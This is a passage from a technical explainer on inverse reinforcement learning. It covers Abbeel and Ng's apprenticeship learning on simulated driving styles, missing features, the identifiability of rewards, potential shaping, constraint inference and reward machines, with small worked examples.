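The robot needed more help from a person to handle differences that the contacts did not capture. After a demonstration on one door lock, it turned the key in all 20 trials on that lock but in none on a taller lock that looked different. The program detected the error because the key did not drop into the keyhole. After a person guided the key to the hole, the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 trials on the taller lock. After a person also demonstrated how to wiggle the key, it succeeded in all 20.

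This method needs far less data than *TaRL*, which used 1,000 recordings for each simulated task and a further round of policy training. But people had to specify the four types of contact in advance, whereas the *TaRL* network learned its patterns from the recordings. Neither method infers how hard to press. Li and Brock set the force limits by hand, at 5 newtons for the puzzles and locks, 10 for latches and 25 for drawers with sprung handles, though they think the demonstration could supply some of these values.

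Their method also depends on contacts that begin and end. They expect it to fail at peeling and grinding, where contact is continuous, and at writing, where the shape of the movement is the goal. Ironing would be difficult too, because the iron stays on the cloth and only the force changes.

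## Learning driving styles from two minutes of driving

Li and Brock could set a force limit by hand because it is a single number, but a reward function for highway driving needs an exact weight for each of many considerations. Abbeel and Ng list some of them: keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the curb and from pedestrians, holding a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down the weights with any confidence.

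Abbeel and Ng granted that the goal may be easy to put in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but a learning program needs it as a function of measurable things such as the car's lane. In practice, engineers guess at a reward function, watch what the robot does, and adjust. Abbeel and Ng considered this a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning. People teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating rather than by listing weights.

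### A reward as a weighted sum of features

A feature is a measured property of a state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 during a collision. Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features φ₁, …, φₖ:

*R*(*x*) = *w*₁φ₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₖφₖ(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

The driver's weights *w* are unknown. Their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward in any state between −1 and 1.

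The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(*x*₀) + γφ(*x*₁) + γ²φ(*x*₂) + …]

If γ is 0.9 and a car spends its first three time steps in the right lane and then leaves it for good, the total for the right-lane feature is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, compared with 10 for a car that never leaves the lane.

The weights stay the same throughout a trip, so applying them at every step gives the same total as applying them once at the end. The expected return of a policy is therefore *w* · μ(π), and two policies with the same feature expectations μ(π) earn the same return under any weights.

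Abbeel and Ng use this to avoid having to know the weights. Suppose the robot's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then

|expert's return − robot's return| = |*w* · μ_expert − *w* · μ_robot|

≤ ‖*w*‖ ‖μ_expert − μ_robot‖

≤ ε

The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which *w* · *v* is at most the length of *w* times the length of *v*. The third holds because the length of *w* is at most 1. So a robot that nearly matches the expert's feature expectations also nearly matches the expert's return, whatever the expert's weights are. This holds even if the expert doesn't drive optimally.

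### Searching for a matching policy

The program estimates μ_expert by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded demonstrations. It then looks for policies that match.

1. It starts with a randomly chosen policy and computes its feature expectations.
2. It finds the trial weights *ŵ*, of length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin *t*. In symbols, it maximizes *t* subject to *ŵ* · μ_expert ≥ *ŵ* · μ(πⱼ) + *t* for every earlier policy πⱼ.
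3. If *t* is no larger than ε, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward *ŵ* · φ(*x*).
5. It computes that policy's feature expectations, adds the policy to the collection, and goes back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. It is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses to separate two groups of points. A simpler version, which needs no special solver, tracks one blend of the earlier policies and sets the trial weights to the expert's feature expectations minus the blend's.

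As a small example of the simpler version, suppose feature expectations are rescaled to shares of driving time, and the expert spends 60 percent of the time in the right lane and never collides, written as (0.6, 0). The random first policy gives (0.2, 0.1). The gap is (0.4, −0.1), so the trial reward strongly favors the right lane and mildly penalizes collisions. The best policy under this reward might stay in the right lane and hit other cars there, giving (1.0, 0.1). An equal blend of the two policies gives (0.6, 0.1), which matches the expert's time in the right lane but has too many collisions. The new gap is (0, −0.1), so the next trial reward penalizes only collisions.

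Those last weights describe what the policies found so far still get wrong. They would be a poor description of the expert, since they imply that the expert has no interest in the right lane.

When the search stops, the program has a collection of policies. For any weights the expert might have, at least one of these policies performs within ε of the expert, but the program cannot identify which one. A person can look through the policies and choose one, with at most *k* + 1 to consider after some pruning. Alternatively, the program can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the average close to the expert's. The mixture can look odd, because if the expert splits the time evenly between two lanes, a coin toss between always driving on the left and always driving on the right is a perfect match. Later maximum-entropy methods produce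 a single distribution over behavior instead.

### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Two theorems describe how much work this takes. By the first, the search stops after a number of rounds of order

*k*/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(*k*/((1 − γ)ε))

The proof shows that every round shrinks the remaining distance by at least a fixed factor until it drops below ε. By the other theorem, the robot's return falls short of the expert's by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations *m* satisfies

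*m* ≥ 2*k*/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2*k*/δ)

Both theorems assume that the features are known, that there are finitely many states, and that the program can find the best policy for any weights it tries. Finding that policy normally requires a model or simulator of the environment. The guarantee about return also assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features.

The numbers are reassuring mainly because they are finite and grow only slightly faster than the number of features. With 15 features, as in the driving experiment below, and ε set to a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations for 95 percent confidence. The proof limits the number of rounds to about 11,000. These are worst-case figures, and the experiments needed far fewer demonstrations and rounds.

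### Against direct imitation on a grid

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells. An agent could try to move in four directions, but 30 percent of its moves went in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions with one feature each. About a tenth of the regions had a reward, and the program had to learn from the routes of an expert who knew where the rewards were.

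They compared it with three ways of copying the expert directly. One repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. With 16,384 cells, a few demonstrations leave most of the grid uncovered. The other two learned one rule for each region. One took the expert's most common action there, and the other chose actions at random in the same proportions as the expert. These two did better at first but never reached the expert's performance, because the right direction can change within a region.

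The inverse method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. It needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng gave it the regions that carried rewards, but not the size of those rewards.

The comparison favors their method in two ways. The program could plan with the exact probabilities of every move, which the copying methods did not use. Its score was also that of the best policy in its collection, picked using the true reward, which nobody would have in a real application. Neither advantage seems large enough to explain the whole difference. A route to a distant reward passes through many cells, and a program that has located the reward can plan from any of them.

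### Five drivers

The driving simulator put the car on a three-lane highway at 25 meters per second (56 miles an hour), faster than all the other traffic. At each moment the program could steer toward one of the lanes or drive off the road on either side. Since the speed was fixed, leaving the road was sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

Five of the 15 features recorded which of the three lanes the car was in, or whether it was off the road to the left or right. The other ten recorded the distance in car lengths to the closest car in the same lane, with zero meaning a collision.

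One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which gave 1,200 samples per style at ten a second:

- nice: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road;
- nasty: hit as many cars as possible;
- right lane nice: stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting anyone;
- right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, and return to hit cars in the right lane;
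- middle lane: stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars.

The program ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection. They report that the chosen policy reproduced the character of the driving for every style. The table gives their figures for the nice and nasty drivers, with feature expectations as percentages of driving time.

| | Collision | Off road, left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
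|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: driver | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.3 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| Nice: learned policy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 22.9 | 60.4 | 7.6 |
| Nice: weight | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty: driver | 11.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Nasty: learned policy | 13.3 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 32.0 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| Nasty: weight | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |

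The nice policy is within about four percentage points of its driver on every feature shown. The nasty policy spends much less time in the middle lane than its driver did, but it hits slightly more cars, which was the aim of that style, so how good the match is depends on which feature matters. The theorems guarantee a good match for the best mixture of policies, but the researchers chose a single policy that looked right to them, so their judgment supplied part of the goal. There was no true reward to score the policies against, so the evidence for success is the feature table and videos.

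### Reading the weights

Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense. Collisions lower the reward for the nice driver and raise it for the nasty one. The method can also distinguish between drivers who collide equally often. The right-lane-nasty driver and the middle-lane driver both spent 6 percent of their time in collisions. The collision weight was 0.1079 for the right-lane-nasty driver, the largest of that driver's six weights, and 0.0094 for the middle-lane driver, who hit cars only because they were in the way.

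But the guarantee covers only the robot's performance, not the weights, and many different weights can make the same driving optimal. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, yet the weights for those lanes are practically equal. The middle-lane driver had no stated preference between the outer lanes, yet the right lane's weight is −0.5099 and the left lane's is −0.2765.

Such results arise because the algorithm sets its trial weights from the gap between the driver and a blend of earlier policies, as in the small example. In the paper's table, the five position weights for each style add up to zero, within rounding, as differences between two sets of time shares should. A strongly negative weight on the right lane may mean only that the earlier policies spent a lot of time there. The theorems do not support using these weights on another highway as a record of what the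 driver wanted.

### When a needed feature is missing

The researchers chose the 15 features, and the program could only assign weights to those. None of them counts lane changes, although "not changing lanes too often" was among Abbeel and Ng's examples of good driving. A policy that swerved every second could match a driver who changed lanes twice if it spent the same share of time in each lane.

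If the true reward contains a remainder that no weighting of the features can express, Abbeel and Ng state that the loss in performance grows at most in proportion to the remainder's largest value. The remainder can lower the robot's reward and raise the expert's at every step, so the loss can reach 2/(1 − γ) times that value. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and a remainder of 0.01 could cause a loss of 2, while a remainder of 0.3 could cause a loss of 60.

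Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, show how bad the result can be with an example of five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert heads right and then moves back and forth between the two best cells. The learner's only feature records whether it is in the central cell. A policy that heads left and moves between the two worst cells visits the center just as often, so it matches the demonstration perfectly on that feature. The expert could make the learner's worst outcome less bad by performing worse itself. If the expert moves between the center and the cell to its right, the only other matching policy moves between the center and the cell to its left.

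Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call teaching risk. When the learner simply lacks some of the features, it is the length of the missing part of the true weights, after scaling all the weights to length 1. If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.6 and the learner lacks the second feature, the risk is 0.6. For a learner that matches every feature it has,

performance gap ≤ teaching risk × ‖μ_expert − μ_robot‖

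where the distance covers all the true features, including the missing ones. In the five-cell example the risk is 1, the maximum. Haug and colleagues also ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on grids with 100 true features. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but learners often did well even when it was fairly high, so the bound is pessimistic. It also takes the true weights to calculate the risk, which makes it a tool for a teacher who knows the goal and wants to decide which feature or sensor to add.

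A robot may be able to detect a missing feature itself. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person pushes a robot arm away as it carries a cup over a laptop. If no weighting of the robot's features explains the push well, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. The person moves the robot's hand outwards from above the laptop several times, in different directions, and a network learns a quantity that falls from 1 to 0 along each path. In three tests on a real arm, the resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than rewards a network learned from full demonstrations. Twelve people with technical backgrounds also taught usable features in simulation, but Bobu and colleagues had told them which features to teach.

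The robot may also fail to learn a feature on its list because the demonstrator neglects it. Calinon's program would treat the resulting variation as a sign that the demonstrator doesn't care about the feature. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot compares the variation in each feature with that of simulated demonstrators who do or don't care about it. It then names the doubtful feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those given without guidance made it worse by 0.018. Both changes are small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature.

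Language models have made it easier to list candidate features. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses one to identify which parts of the state matter from a spoken or written instruction. But the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still learns a weighted sum over a given set of candidate features, much as Abbeel and Ng's program did.

Sometimes the recording lacks something the expert could see. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may then conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors chose badly a quarter of the time. Similarly, a driver who changes lanes because of brake lights far ahead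 would appear erratic in data that includes only the nearest car.

### When the controls hold the demonstrator back

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the robot will do about as well as the demonstrator is less useful if the demonstrator was struggling with a joystick. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, study competent people whose controls stop them from showing the best movement. For example, a joystick that moves an arm along one axis at a time turns a smooth reach into separate slides. Ranking the recordings from worst to best can help when the demonstrator was careless, because the recordings include some better attempts. It helps less here because no recording contains the smooth reach.

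Their solution is to ignore the person's actions and learn only how close each state is to the goal.

1. A network *f* learns from the demonstrations to give a state δⁿ if it came *n* steps before the goal. With δ = 0.95, the goal scores 1 and a state ten steps earlier scores about 0.6.
2. The robot practices by reinforcement learning, and its reward for each step is the rise in closeness, *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁) − *f*(*x*ₜ).
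3. The program estimates how far to trust *f* in each state the robot visits. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off and checks how much the answers vary.
4. When the robot travels between two trusted states by a route nobody demonstrated, the program fills in the values along the way. If the trusted states are 20 and 10 steps from the goal, the state halfway between them gets the value for 15 steps, about 0.46.
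5. The network retrains on these values, and practice continues.

An earlier method used the first two steps but discouraged shortcuts, because it trained the network to score everything the robot visited near zero unless it resembled the demonstrations. Filling in the values gives a shortcut credit for the progress it makes. The program phases in the filled-in values because, in one test, the robot failed to learn when it used them from the start.

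On a simulated grid, the demonstrator could move only along rows and columns and took 32 steps. The robot could also move diagonally and averaged 25.2 steps, close to the minimum of 24. No other method beat the demonstrator. In a maze where the demonstrator could accelerate only a tenth as hard as the robot, the demonstrator averaged 264 steps, the earlier method 113, and the new method about 100. Li and colleagues also added a time penalty to the earlier method, but it made almost no difference.

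They then taught a real arm to pick up a cube. People gave 550 demonstrations in simulation, using a game controller that moved one axis at a time. They trained the policies in simulation too, then transferred them to the arm. Behavior cloning took 100 seconds per attempt, and the new method took 12. The cube always started in one of three places, so the experiment tested speed more than adaptability.

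The method requires a goal state that the robot can approach. It would suit parking better than the five driving styles, which have no end point and consist entirely of how the car behaves as it drives.

Some tasks are too hard to demonstrate through a robot's controls. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026), operators tried to use two robot arms to carry a plate of tomatoes, hand over a marker and stand it upright, and pour wine. They succeeded once in 30 attempts, but they could say what went wrong, such as the plate tilting. An AI coding agent wrote rules that corrected dangerous commands, for instance by keeping both grippers at the same height, and revised them after each batch of attempts. Operators could give useful demonstrations only after these rules specified part of the goal. With the final rules, they succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts. Policies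 trained on the new recordings succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts with the rules still active and 8 of 30 without them.

If the only problem with the demonstrations is that they are slow, a robot can speed up without inferring a reward. *SAIL* (2025) ran cloned policies up to 3.2 times faster than the demonstrations on real robots, and slowed down for complex movements. But a recording of slow movement does not show whether the controls were clumsy or the person was being careful. Someone carrying a full cup moves slowly on purpose, and a reward only for progress toward the table would encourage the robot to hurry.

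*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) uses two kinds of demonstration to distinguish slowness caused by the task from slowness caused by remote control. Some people drive a robot remotely, while others use a handheld gripper and move at a more natural pace. If people also slow down with the gripper, the task is the likelier reason. The program learns from both groups, then predicts how fast the gripper users would have followed the remote drivers' paths. A policy trained on the retimed recordings stacked three cups in about 3.5 seconds, compared with 14.7 for *SAIL*.

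## Why the same behavior fits many reward functions

Abbeel and Ng's program could match a driver on one highway without finding the driver's true reward. A robot in new surroundings needs the true reward, but demonstrations may not determine it. Researchers call a reward identifiable if unlimited data could determine it. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the question of identifiability to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether the best way of controlling a system reveals the cost function it minimizes.

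### A corridor of three cells

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of three cells. At each step it can move left, move right or stay, but it cannot leave the corridor. It receives the reward of the cell it enters, and staying counts as entering the same cell again. The discount factor is 0.9. A demonstrator always heads for cell 3 and stays there.

The rewards for cells 1, 2 and 3 might be (0, 1, 2) or (0.5, 0, 1). The table gives the discounted total for each possible first move, if the robot copies the demonstrator after that move. Under the first reward, for example, staying in cell 3 forever earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 20.

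| Cell | First move | Total under (0, 1, 2) | Total under (0.5, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | 17.1 | 8.6 |
| 1 | Right | 19 | 9 |
| 2 | Left | 17.1 | 8.6 |
| 2 | Stay | 19 | 9 |
| 2 | Right | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | Left | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | Stay | 20 | 10 |

In every cell, the demonstrator's move has the highest total under both rewards, so both make the demonstrated behavior optimal. A reward of zero everywhere also makes it optimal, because then all policies are equally good.

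Suppose somebody closes cell 3. Under the first reward, the robot should go to cell 2 and stay there, for a total reward of 10 if it starts in cell 1. Under the second, it should stay in cell 1, for a total of 5. If the first reward is the true one and the robot has learned the second, it will stay in cell 1 and earn nothing. More recordings from the open corridor would never have revealed the mistake.

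### The full set of rewards that fit

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy π optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the condition is

(*P*_π − *P*_u)(*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 for every action *u*

The terms have the following meanings:

- *R* is the list of rewards, one for each state.
- *P*_π is a table of the probabilities of each next state when the robot follows the demonstrator's policy.
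- *P*_u is the same table for a robot that takes action *u* instead.
- (*I* − γ*P*_π)⁻¹ adds up the future. *I* is the identity matrix, and the inverse equals *I* + γ*P*_π + γ²*P*_π² + …, so multiplying it by *R* gives the total for being in each state and following the demonstrator from there.

The condition therefore requires that, from every state, the demonstrator's action leads to a future at least as good as any other action does. In the corridor it comes down to two inequalities:

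*R*₃ ≥ *R*₂ and 0.1*R*₂ + 0.9*R*₃ ≥ *R*₁

Neither settles whether cell 1 or cell 2 is better, which is all that matters after cell 3 closes.

To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that maximizes the gap between the demonstrator's action and the next-best action, summed over all states, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the penalty favors rewards that are zero in most states. With the rewards kept within fixed limits, this maximization is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

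The gaps in the corridor add up to 2.9*R*₃ − 1.9*R*₂ − *R*₁. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the rule gives (−1, −1, 1) when λ is below 1, (0, −1, 1) when it is between 1 and 1.9, and (0, 0, 1) when it is between 1.9 and 2.9. A larger λ makes every reward zero. None of these gives cell 2 a higher reward than cell 1. If the true reward is (0, 1, 2), the rule will send the robot to cell 2 rather than cell 1 only by luck, whatever λ the engineer picks. Ng and Russell describe their selection rules as heuristics.

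### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward never matter. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that an engineer can give every state a number Φ(*x*), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from *x* to *x*′ to

*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*x*′) − Φ(*x*)

without changing the best policy. The progress reward in *Event2Reward* uses the same formula.

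In the corridor with rewards (0, 1, 2), giving cell 2 a potential of 10 and the other cells zero changes the individual rewards but not the total for either plan below. The reward for moving from cell 1 to cell 2 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, and the reward for moving on to cell 3 becomes 2 − 10 = −8, which makes cell 2 look like the goal. The reward for staying in cell 2 becomes 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, so a robot that starts in cell 1 and stops in cell 2 gets a total of 10, as before. If it continues to cell 3 and stays there, it gets 10 + 0.9 × (−8) + 0.81 × 20 = 19, also as before. After discounting, the potential added when the robot enters a state cancels the potential subtracted when it leaves. This leaves only −Φ for the starting state, which is the same for every plan.

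Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy if the engineer knows nothing more about the surroundings. The change from (0, 1, 2) to (0.5, 0, 1) is neither shaping nor multiplication. It preserved the best policy in the open corridor only because of the layout, and no longer did so when one cell was closed.

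### What mistakes, impatience and deadlines reveal

A demonstrator who sometimes errs can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. Suppose the demonstrator picks each move with a probability proportional to exp(total), using the totals in the table. In cell 2 they would go left 4 percent of the time under (0, 1, 2) and 15 percent under (0.5, 0, 1), because the mistake lowers the total by less under the second reward. With enough recordings, these frequencies determine the differences between the three rewards. This calculation requires knowing how the demonstrator's errors arise, and in practice nobody knows that exactly.

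It also depends on there being one reward per cell. Cao and colleagues consider rewards that can differ for every action in every state, with a demonstrator whose randomness has a known strength α. They prove that for any function *v* of the states, exactly one reward explains the demonstrator's policy and has *v* as its value function, the best achievable total from each state once randomness earns a bonus:

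*R*(*x*, *u*) = α log π(*u* | *x*) + *v*(*x*) − γ Σ *p*(*x*′ | *x*, *u*) *v*(*x*′)

The observed frequencies determine the first term. The rest is potential shaping with Φ = −*v*, averaged over the possible next states, and the data do not constrain it. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The corridor has seven possible moves, so there are seven unknown rewards. The probabilities in each cell add up to one, so the frequencies give only four independent numbers, leaving three unknowns, one per cell. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind beyond finite sets of states and actions.

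Cao and colleagues argue that the same behavior fits many reward functions because each choice depends on both the immediate reward and the value of future rewards. To separate the two, a program can compare behavior under the same reward with two different discount factors or in two different environments. Cao and colleagues prove that this usually determines the reward up to an additive constant.

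The corridor shows why a second discount factor helps. With a discount factor of 0.1, later rewards count for very little. Under (0.5, 0, 1), a demonstrator in cell 1 would then stay there for a total discounted reward of 0.56 instead of heading right for 0.11. Under (0, 1, 2), they would still head right. Observing one such impatient demonstrator is therefore enough to distinguish the two reward functions, which would be impossible with any number of patient demonstrators.

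However, the theorem requires that no shaping term, other than a constant, look the same in both environments. If the environments are almost alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies can produce large errors in the reward.

A deadline can have the same effect, because people act differently when little time remains. For a reward that does not change over time, Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one environment with a known deadline is enough. The corridor meets these conditions when the demonstrator starts in cell 1 and has a deadline of three steps, provided the program knows the demonstrator's action probabilities at every step and any final reward.

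### Same task, same surroundings

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, count the remaining ambiguity as harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in the intended use. If that use is to compute the best policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place, the ambiguity is harmless for most kinds of data. One exception is error-free comparisons between attempts, which show which attempt is better but not by how much. A robot in an unpredictable environment needs the size of the difference to decide how much to risk for a better result.

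The zero reward fits the demonstrations but allows the robot to do anything. Skalse and colleagues exclude this apparent counterexample by assuming that an optimal demonstrator uses every equally good action at least occasionally, so an action that never appears must be worse.

"The same surroundings" must also include the same starting points. If every recording in the corridor starts in cell 2, the demonstrator never enters cell 1, and the reward (0.95, 0, 1) fits the recordings. A robot that starts in cell 1 with this reward will stay there, because staying earns 9.5 in total and walking to cell 3 earns 9.

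A learned reward can be wrong by any amount when the environment starts responding differently to the robot's actions. Suppose the floor of cell 1 is slippery, so a push to the right moves the robot into cell 2 only half the time. A reward of 2 for arriving and 0 for slipping back averages 1 per push. So does a reward of −98 for arriving and 100 for slipping back. No demonstration on the slippery floor can distinguish them, because the demonstrator cannot choose between arriving and slipping. On a dry floor, where every push succeeds, the first reward function gives 2 per push and the second gives −98.

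Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever a new environment changes the probabilities of the next state, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can assign any value to an action. Their proof uses rewards that depend on the robot's next state. Ruling out such rewards reduces the possible error, but closing cell 3 caused a problem even when each cell had one fixed reward.

### Choosing where to watch

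If more data from one environment cannot remove the ambiguity, the teacher must choose other environments to use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that makes this choice for a teacher who knows the reward. It first picks environments that together rule out as many wrong rewards as possible, then picks informative feedback that takes little effort to give within each. In environments held back for testing, learners taught this way performed much better than those whose teacher spread the same amount of feedback evenly.

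Larian and colleagues also compared kinds of feedback in a small example. With five pieces of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the set of possible rewards most, because a demonstration compares the chosen action with every alternative at each step. Comparisons between whole attempts narrowed it most when feedback was unlimited, since they can cover behavior that no good demonstrator would show.

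A robot that does not know the reward has to work out for itself where to ask. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest varying things that a laboratory can change cheaply, such as the mass, friction or starting place of an object, because each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. Their method has two phases:

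1. The program requests demonstrations in every available setup in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward.
2. It then works out, for each setup, how strongly the expert's behavior there depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It requests the next demonstrations in the setup where this dependence is strongest, updates its estimate and repeats.

After *n* rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in the worst of the available setups shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, however many setups there are. In other setups, some error may remain even with more demonstrations. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the program has the correct value for how random the expert is. If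 the program's estimate of this randomness is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an extra error.

Suboptimal demonstrators can also supply variety. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives conditions under which a finite number of such demonstrators is enough to rule out every reward function that is wrong by more than a chosen amount.

Other recent work narrows the set of possible rewards by adding assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards with a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to define one standard representative of the set. This gives a program a definite target to estimate, but it is not evidence that the demonstrator had that reward in mind.

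### A detour: dislike or prohibition?

Someone carrying a cup walks five meters around a rug instead of four meters straight across it. They may dislike stepping on the rug, or they may have been told never to. If they dislike it, the detour implies that they would walk at least one extra meter to avoid it. In another room, where going around adds three meters, a robot that has learned a penalty equivalent to two meters of walking will cross the rug, but one that has learned a prohibition will not.

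If the person crossed the rug to avoid a very long detour, the recording would show that they only disliked crossing it. But no number of detours can prove that crossing is forbidden, since a large enough penalty would explain even the longest detour. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods for inferring constraints therefore generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior. Without the preference for a small set, a program could infer that every place the demonstrator didn't visit is forbidden.

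Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, show how this works:

1. An engineer supplies the cost that the demonstrator was keeping low, such as the length of the path.
2. The program generates paths with the same start and end that the robot could physically follow and that cost less than the demonstration.
3. Because the demonstrator took none of these cheaper paths, the program assumes that each of them breaks a rule somewhere.
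4. It looks for forbidden regions that contain at least one point of every cheaper path and no point of any demonstration.
5. If every region that fits contains a particular point, the program marks that point as unsafe. If none of them does, it marks the point as safe.

The method fixes the cost in advance, which leaves a prohibition as the only possible explanation for the detour. A follow-up, *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020), relaxed this assumption and tested two families of possible costs on the same demonstrations around a box. The first family had only two adjustable weights, but they could be negative, so the demonstrator might have wanted a long path. The program could not mark any point as safe or unsafe. The second family had 20 weights, all positive, so every candidate penalized movement,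 and the program recovered the box exactly. A program can therefore identify a constraint while quite uncertain about the cost, provided it can rule out a preference for long paths.

The later method also worked with imperfect human demonstrations. In five virtual-reality demonstrations, people showed a simulated seven-joint arm how to serve drinks. Assuming that they kept the joint movements short, the program inferred 15 limits, including the edges of the bar and the cabinet, how far the drink could tilt, and a zone around the customer that the arm should not enter.

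Demonstrators with different aims provide another kind of evidence, because a rule that binds all of them should show up in everyone's behavior. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use such demonstrations to infer both shared constraints and individual preferences. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not represent prohibitions separately from the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that the learned reward can absorb constraints missing from the data. A driver who avoids a closed road would appear to dislike it, and a robot with the learned reward would keep avoiding the road after it reopened.

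### Rewards that depend on the order of events

A warehouse robot must repeatedly visit a pickup point and then a drop-off point. From the same spot, it should head one way before the pickup and another way after it, so no reward based on position alone can explain what it does. A reward machine adds the missing memory with a small diagram of stages, called nodes, connected by arrows. Each place has a label, such as "pickup", and entering a place with that label moves the machine along an arrow and gives the robot the reward attached to that arrow.

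In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the labels and the arrows from behavior. If the robot acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. Their program collects such pairs of histories, and a logic solver finds every machine and labeling consistent with all the pairs.

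Histories longer than the number of cells times the square of the largest possible number of nodes provably add nothing. For 16 cells and at most four nodes, that limit is 256 steps. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so nobody could list all those of 256 steps. In a task where the robot patrolled four rooms in order, histories of up to nine steps were enough to find the right machine, but even these gave 414 million useful pairs.

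The program therefore starts with short histories and chooses further ones to ask about. It samples some of the machines that still fit and looks for a pair of slightly longer histories that half of them put in the same node and half put in different nodes. If the robot acts differently after the two histories, the program rules out about half of the candidates. If the robot acts the same way, the program rules out none, because two nodes can have the same action. The program then adds the result to what it knows, lengthens the histories by one step and repeats.

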